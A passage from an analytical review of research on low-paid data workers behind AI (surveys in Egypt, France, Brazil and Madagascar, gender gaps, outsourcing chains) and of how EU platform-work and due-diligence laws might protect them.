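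Three quarters of the workers say they need platform income to pay their bills, but most can't count on a steady amount. The largest group in the survey had seen its earnings vary sharply over the previous three months. More hours at 1.22 dollars an hour would help many of them, but the platforms may not have enough tasks to offer. Low monthly earnings are evidence of too little work as well as low pay, and a higher minimum rate would fix only the low pay.

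The report also says that hourly rates "remain frozen" since a 2018 ILO survey, but it compares them with a figure of 4.43 dollars, which would mean that pay had fallen by more than 70%. It first presents 4.43 dollars as the average across 75 countries and later as the rate in developing countries. The ILO survey's average for Africa, which Tubaro and colleagues give as 1.33 dollars, is a better comparison. The report's average of 1.22 dollars is consistent with frozen pay by that measure, though it covers a single country rather than a continent.

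Egyptian women earned slightly less than men, 49 dollars to 54, which Raymond and colleagues take as a sign of greater financial difficulty. The whole gap is explained by women working fewer hours, 11.5 a week to men's 12.7. The clearer differences are that women were twice as likely as men to have no other job and that more of them checked for new tasks several times a day.

### The third shift

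Sociologists use the term "second shift" for the housework that employed women do when they get home. Tubaro, Coville and colleagues argue in *Hidden inequalities* (2022) that micro-work is a third shift for many French women. Women in the French survey did 70 minutes more housework a day than men. The gap was 12 minutes among people without children and 104 minutes among parents.

Men and women spent about the same total time on tasks, but men described long sessions after work or after dinner, while women logged in more often and for shorter periods. Over 70% of mothers worked during office hours. One interviewee, a 50-year-old engineer raising three children alone, did tasks in front of the television and sometimes in her lunch break. She made 80 to 100 euros a month, far above the average.

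The researchers suggest that this pattern lowers women's earnings, because people who work in short bursts can't search for the best tasks. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and they rely on earlier studies for the claim that women earn less.

In the group's Brazilian results, women also log in more often than men (68% do so at least once a day, compared with 56% of men), but unlike French women, they earn slightly more. Viana Braz and colleagues attribute this partly to logging in often and partly to working at better-paid times of day. Good tasks go quickly, so frequent visits could well be an advantage. The French account is convincing about women's lack of free time, but evidence of their hourly earnings is needed to show that this lowers their pay.

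In Brazil, too, women do more housework than men. They reported almost 14 hours a week, 60% more than the men, who reported a little over eight and a half. The figure of "almost 40%" in the comparison with Argentina and Venezuela is how much less the men do. About 39% of the women had no income except from platforms, compared with 24% of the men. Data work fits around children more easily than driving or delivering food does, but it doesn't pay enough to make these women financially independent.

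### Whom workers know and who helps them

Data work could still be worth doing if it led to a better job in technology. The group can't test this directly, because it hasn't followed workers over time. Instead, it looks at whether they know anyone who could help. It uses a position generator, a survey question that lists occupations and asks people whether they know someone in each. The French version lists 48 occupations, eight of them in computing and digital technology. Respondents name at most one contact for each and say whether that person is a man or a woman.

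Men and women had networks of about the same size overall, but on average men knew someone in 2.65 of the eight technology jobs and women in 1.72. To measure how far each group's contacts share its gender, Tubaro and colleagues subtract the number of other-gender contacts from the number of same-gender contacts and divide by the total. The result is +1 if all of a group's contacts share its gender and −1 if none do. For technology jobs, men scored 0.67 and women −0.47.

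Women made up 21% of the technology contacts in the survey, which mostly reflects who works in the industry, since about 23% of French digital workers were women. But women were 26% of female respondents' technology contacts and only 16% of male respondents', so men knew fewer women in technology than the makeup of the industry would predict. The method shows who could ask for advice, but not whether anyone asked or got a job as a result.

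The Egyptian survey also includes a position generator. Most respondents knew someone in technology, usually a friend. Only 7% of these ties were between two women, but this share would have been low anyway because the sample included so few women.

Workers also help one another. In the Latin American surveys, Venezuelans were the most likely to join online groups, and they often started them. One group's 18-year-old founder wanted to help newcomers to Microworkers and get help in return. Members tell each other when a task appears, even though they are competing for it. Julian Posada, who has also studied Venezuelan data workers, found that they also depend on their families and local communities. A questionnaire about one person's earnings can easily miss this support.

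In Brazil, Viana Braz spent 2020 and 2021 observing 24 WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and later recruited interviewees from them. The later survey found that only 22% of workers were in such groups, though a study that began there might have given the impression that most were. It also found that 70% knew nobody else who did this work.

French workers are the most isolated. Tubaro and colleagues attribute this to how little most of them depend on the work, since people who do a few tasks alongside a job have no reason to spend time learning from others, let alone organising. Egyptian workers have more at stake and run their own groups, but one focus-group member recalled that workers who complained together about a pay cut had been banned.

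In a 2021 article, *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?*, Tubaro developed a broader idea from the study of ties. Economic sociologists use "embeddedness" to mean how much economic exchange depends on lasting relationships, usually personal ones such as friendship and kinship. Tubaro adds the ties of ownership and control between companies. On a platform that only matches clients with workers, those ties are thin and workers are on their own. When the platform is part of a chain of outsourcing companies, workers are in what Tubaro calls "deep embeddedness", with tighter control but also better rewards.

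Workers get access to UHRS, the Microsoft platform that Egyptian respondents had used most, through another company, such as Clickworker. Such a chain can delay payment. One worker told Raymond and colleagues that payments from UHRS stay at Clickworker for 39 days before going to PayPal, and then take until the start of the next month to reach a bank card.

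## How AI companies reach data workers, and who is responsible for them

Clickworker is one of many intermediaries between AI producers and data workers. HUSh's main result is that these arrangements vary widely. Some clients post tasks on an open platform such as Microworkers and have no further contact with the people who do them. Others work with the same subcontractor for years. Most platforms fall between these two, according to Casilli's summary for ANR.

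### Marketplaces, firms and deep labour platforms

*Where does AI come from?*, by Tubaro and colleagues, compares France, Madagascar and Venezuela and argues that how a company reaches workers depends largely on the kind of work. Preparing data often requires a lot of material from many different people, who don't have to know anything confidential, so an open platform suits it well. Verification and impersonation usually involve smaller volumes, stricter standards and more secrecy. A company that presents human work as software doesn't want the workers to talk about it, so it looks for a supplier it can trust.

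The fieldwork mostly fits this account. The team found workers doing preparation under every arrangement, and verification and impersonation mainly where clients had closer ties to their suppliers. But in Madagascar, the team found impersonation in informal businesses too, some of which operate from living rooms or cybercafes and don't officially employ anyone. So the need for secrecy doesn't always lead clients to suppliers that offer secure jobs.

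Venezuelans on open platforms can choose their hours but have no guaranteed income, and solving a thousand captchas pays between 50 cents and 1.50 dollars. Employees of Malagasy subcontractors have contracts, an office, colleagues and steadier pay, though the contracts are often short and the pay is often late. French workers work alone at home, do better-paid tasks and usually have another job. It is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to the work arrangement, because the three countries also have very different economies. Venezuelans would probably earn little under any arrangement while local wages are so low.

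The group uses the term "deep labour platforms" for the middle of the range. Such a platform sells the client a finished service, then finds the workers through other platforms, temp agencies or small companies. Miceli and colleagues give Appen, Telus International and Pactera as examples. A worker might answer an advert on a job app, complete the hiring process on another site, do the tasks on a platform and get paid through another. The platform trains and monitors these workers but usually doesn't employ them. The name is a play on "deep learning", in which data pass through many layers of a neural network.

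One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users, working for an American technology company through a Chinese platform. The platform had advertised the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish subcontractor handled recruitment, and a contractor in Italy managed the daily work. A worker in this position would find it hard to know which company to contact first about late pay.

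### How many companies use platforms directly

For *Crowdworking in France and Germany* (2021), Belletti, Erdsiek and colleagues studied the clients' side by adding four questions to existing business surveys. They asked whether the company used "crowd work", what it could use it for, what its main goal would be, and what the obstacles were. Managers at 786 German companies, including large ones, answered ZEW's survey in September 2020, and 3,323 small and medium-sized French companies answered Bpifrance's about three months later.

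In France, 12% of manufacturers, 14% of construction companies and 16% of service and trade companies used crowd work. In Germany, 6% of manufacturers and 8% of companies in the "information economy" (IT, media and professional services) used it. Most companies thought their work was unsuitable for crowd work. About half of the French companies and a quarter of the German ones also said they did not want to support it.

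In the survey, "crowd work" meant any paid task assigned through an online platform, including freelance design and programming. Companies mentioned data work less than any other use. Later publications lose this distinction. Miceli and colleagues present the same percentages as rates of microwork use, and Casilli and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that French companies adopt data work services more than German ones. But 12% of German manufacturers saw an actual or possible use for data work, compared with 7% of French manufacturers. Differences between the two questionnaires might explain that gap, but the results don't show that French companies use data work more.

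The survey also misses indirect use, as Miceli and colleagues acknowledge. A small business that buys a ready-made chatbot has no reason to know who labelled the data. The group's study of Madagascar began with the companies that build such products and know who labels their data.

### From a Paris start-up to a worker in Antananarivo

In March 2021 the team began interviewing 30 founders and employees at 22 AI companies in Paris. It soon learned that the companies sent most of their data work to Malagasy subcontractors, according to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. The researchers then interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten companies in Madagascar, first remotely and then in the capital, Antananarivo, and collected 296 questionnaires from workers. Two thirds of the workers were men, most were under 35, and three quarters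 had at least started higher education.

A typical contract, pieced together from what the team found at several companies, might involve a Paris start-up that wants software to recognise people in security footage. The start-up rents computing power from a large American technology company, but it also needs thousands of images in which someone has outlined each person. It orders these from a subcontractor in Antananarivo, which may well have French owners. Of the 48 digital-services companies in Madagascar's tax-free zones, French people own 26 and Malagasy people own nine.

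The start-up sets the quality standards and has a manager on site to look after its interests. A recent graduate who speaks fluent French draws the outlines in a crowded suburban office. He earns between 96 and 126 euros a month, and his income varies because about half of it is a bonus that depends on performance targets. When the subcontractor is short of staff, it passes some of the images to an informal business, where workers have less protection.

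The group's publications differ on how bad this pay is. The Conversation article calls it tiny even by Malagasy standards. Tubaro and colleagues say it is comparable to other jobs in the local outsourcing sector, and Casilli and colleagues say most workers earn more than they would in the informal economy. All three statements can be true if the whole sector pays badly. Workers complained that they couldn't save and that the capital was too expensive for people with young families.

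Team supervisors, who are usually Malagasy too, earn eight to ten times as much as the workers. But foreigners hold most of the middle-management jobs, either as employees of the French client or as expatriates in Antananarivo. Workers more often move sideways than get promoted, for example from annotation to content moderation, and they see the job as temporary.

The team also found a case in which workers in Madagascar did the AI's job. Some French retail chains had installed "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect suspected shoplifting and alert the guards automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were doing the detection manually. *Who makes the images legible?*, a study of two video surveillance systems, found that even when the software works, operators have to interpret what it flags.

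### Do the routes follow old empires?

Casilli and colleagues combine their own results with earlier research to draw a world map of data work. It has three main flows:

- **From Asia westward.** Work goes from India, the Philippines and their neighbours to Europe and, above all, the United States.
- **From Africa to Europe.** Work from Madagascar, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal often passes through intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia. A side branch leads to the Gulf countries and China.
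- **From Latin America to North America.** Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico mainly supply the United States, with a smaller flow to Europe.

They argue that these routes carry traces of colonial rule. France governed Madagascar, Britain governed India, and the United States governed the Philippines. The map doesn't show how much work is sent along each route, so it can't show what share of the total follows colonial ties.

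Casilli and colleagues list exceptions to the pattern of data work following old colonial ties. Spain and Portugal colonised most of Latin America, but the region's work goes mainly to the United States. They call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century policy by which the United States warned European powers to stay out of the Americas. The term describes American influence rather than a colonial inheritance. China's new links to Africa don't fit the pattern either, and India fits only in part, since much of its work goes to the United States instead of Britain.

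Simpler explanations account for much of where data work is done. Low wages explain why people in poorer countries do this work for richer ones, and Venezuelans take American tasks because they are paid in dollars. An existing outsourcing industry explains much about Madagascar, which has handled calls and data entry for foreign companies since the 1990s. In Egypt, by comparison, only 3% of people speak French, but the country also has call centres, and its small data companies have found clients in China and the Gulf.

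Language probably explains why Paris start-ups choose Madagascar over other poor countries with low wages, since even a worker who only outlines people in photographs has to understand instructions from Paris. 26% of Malagasy people speak French because France ruled the island, so language is part of the colonial explanation. French ownership of so many local companies strengthens that explanation. The group's case for it is therefore good for France and its former African colonies, but weak for the world as a whole.

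### Are the clients really employers?

Casilli and colleagues argue that French clients control their subcontractors' work so closely that they have a "quasi-employee" relationship with the workers, without the obligations that French law places on an employer. The managers on site are good evidence of control. To decide whether someone is an employee, French courts look at who gives the orders, checks the work and punishes mistakes. But a worker in Antananarivo already has an employer under Malagasy law, and would struggle to persuade a French court that the client is also their employer.

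Courts have disagreed even in simpler cases. In 2022 France's highest court cleared Clic and Walk, a platform with as many as 700,000 micro-workers, of concealing employment. The same year, a labour court in São Paulo ordered the Brazilian company Ixia to treat its users as employees.

Tubaro and colleagues doubt that employee status would be enough. Malagasy workers often have it but are still poorly paid, because their employers are small companies with little money and strong competition, while the wealth is at the other end of the supply chain. This is a convincing reason to look beyond employment contracts, although the contracts do help. Employees in Madagascar have steadier incomes than people on open platforms. The researchers want a mix of labour law, technology regulation and development policy, including "due diligence" laws that make a company responsible for human rights throughout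 its supply chain.

### EnCOre and the European Parliament

EnCOre asked similar questions about workers inside Europe. Miceli and her colleagues held interviews and focus groups, and in spring 2024 they surveyed 577 people through the platform Prolific. Fewer than a fifth depended on platforms for most of their income, and three quarters earned less than 50 euros a month. Researchers are among Prolific's main clients, and 37% of respondents were students, so the sample may not be typical of people who work on AI.

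The interviews and focus groups revealed other problems. Workers complained that platforms withheld pay arbitrarily. Subcontractors' employees almost always had to sign non-disclosure agreements, which stopped them from talking about their working conditions. Content moderators described serious harm to their mental health. Miceli and colleagues conclude that micro-workers are platform workers and that lawmakers, who tend to think of drivers and couriers, should treat them as such.

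The team took this message to the European Parliament on 22 February 2024, when a panel of micro-workers spoke at a forum of platform workers' unions, campaigners and policymakers. The organisers added the panel's demands to their later publicity. DiPLab's *AI Workers Go To the European Parliament* (2024), an announcement of a second event that November, describes the forum as a "key turning point" in the adoption of the EU's Platform Work Directive. This probably overstates the forum's influence, because the EU institutions had been working on the directive since 2021.

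Miceli and colleagues are also sceptical of voluntary codes. Appen has promised to pay at least the minimum wage, and a group of German platforms that includes Clickworker has signed a ten-point code. But nobody systematically checks whether such promises work, and they cover few workers.

### What European law requires

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It creates a presumption of employment, so if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the platform has to prove that the person is not an employee. It also restricts automated monitoring and gives workers a right to human review of important automated decisions, such as the closure of an account. The directive covers online work and work done through an intermediary.

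The directive applies wherever the platform has its headquarters, but only to work done in the EU, so it doesn't cover someone working in Cairo or Antananarivo. Even in Europe, micro-workers who can refuse any task may find it hard to show that the platform controls them enough to trigger the presumption. The EU's AI Act has no rules about the working conditions of the people who label the data.

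The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive goes further, requiring companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those outside Europe, and to act on what they find. Miceli and colleagues saw it as a promising tool in 2024, but the EU has since weakened it a lot. After amendments in early 2026, it covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They don't have to comply until July 2029. The Paris start-ups in the Madagascar study are far too small to be covered.

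France has had such a law, the duty of vigilance, since 2017, but it too applies only to very large companies. Tubaro and colleagues suggest adapting these laws to smaller AI start-ups. That would close the gap they found in Madagascar, though a start-up with twenty employees could not investigate its suppliers as thoroughly as a multinational.

### Taking companies to court

Members of DiPLab are trying to use existing laws. In the AI-WORLd project they rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which protects workers whether or not they are employees. Le Bonniec and Casilli describe interviews with "AI trainers" in 12 EU countries, more than 50 internal training documents, and complaints that workers had made in California. If the platform has collected personal data illegally, the project's partners hope to hold its clients liable too. They also hope to show unions how to use the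 GDPR on behalf of platform workers. Two of the trainers are to join the project as researchers.

This cleverly avoids the argument over employment status, but it addresses low pay only indirectly, because a platform could comply with every data protection rule and still pay very little.

The notice to Teleperformance directly addresses working conditions. The French union federation and its two Kenyan partners, the Data Labelers Association and The Oversight Lab Africa, accuse the company's Kenyan subsidiary of failing to respect its employees' fundamental rights, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Digital Freedom Fund reports that they want stronger vigilance measures throughout the company's digital supply chain and may sue if it refuses. Under the 2017 law, a company has three months to respond before a court can order it to comply, so a lawsuit could begin in December 2026 at the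 earliest. This case is much easier than that of a start-up and an independent subcontractor because Teleperformance is a French multinational and the moderators work for its own group.

### Recommendations from Egypt

Workers on open platforms outside Europe have little to gain from any of these laws. Egypt's 2025 labour law does not mention digital platforms, although it sets up a fund for irregular workers. Raymond and colleagues recommend that governments count data workers in official statistics, make it easier for them to register their activity, and give them social security. They also want affordable local banking, which would help workers like the 120 respondents who had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

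They advise platforms to pay at least the minimum wage, limit clients' freedom to reject finished work, explain how tasks are allocated, and provide mediation in disputes. Average hourly earnings already exceed the minimum wage, but workers may get nothing for a task the client rejects, so limits on rejection look more useful than a wage floor.

Raymond and colleagues also want clients to open their tasks to as many workers as possible. Egyptians who are shut out of better-paid tasks would welcome this. One said that a task paying 20 dollars in Egypt paid 450 abroad. But if the number of tasks stays the same, opening them to more workers leaves less work for each.

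### Could higher standards cost workers their jobs?

Data work can easily move to another country. If wages doubled in Madagascar, French clients could turn to Senegal or Cameroon, leaving graduates in Antananarivo to look for work in a stagnant job market. Many workers have no better option. In Egypt, 83% said they worked on platforms mainly because they needed the money. The Platform Work Directive carries a milder version of the same risk, since it may raise the cost of work in Europe without affecting competitors elsewhere.

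The best response is to make the buyer responsible for working conditions at all its suppliers. A French company with that obligation gains nothing by replacing a Malagasy subcontractor with an equally bad one in Cameroon. This is the main advantage of due diligence laws over a higher minimum wage in one country.

Tubaro and colleagues also argue that pay is low because powerful buyers play suppliers off against one another, not because the workers are unproductive. If so, clients could afford to pay more without buying less. Even at twice the usual pay, a Malagasy worker would earn at most 252 euros a month, compared with a French minimum wage of about 1,800 euros before tax. But the group has not measured how clients respond to higher prices. Some might drop small and informal suppliers because they are hard to inspect, and the poorest workers would then lose out first. Others might automate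 more of the labelling, which they could do no matter how widely the higher standards applied.
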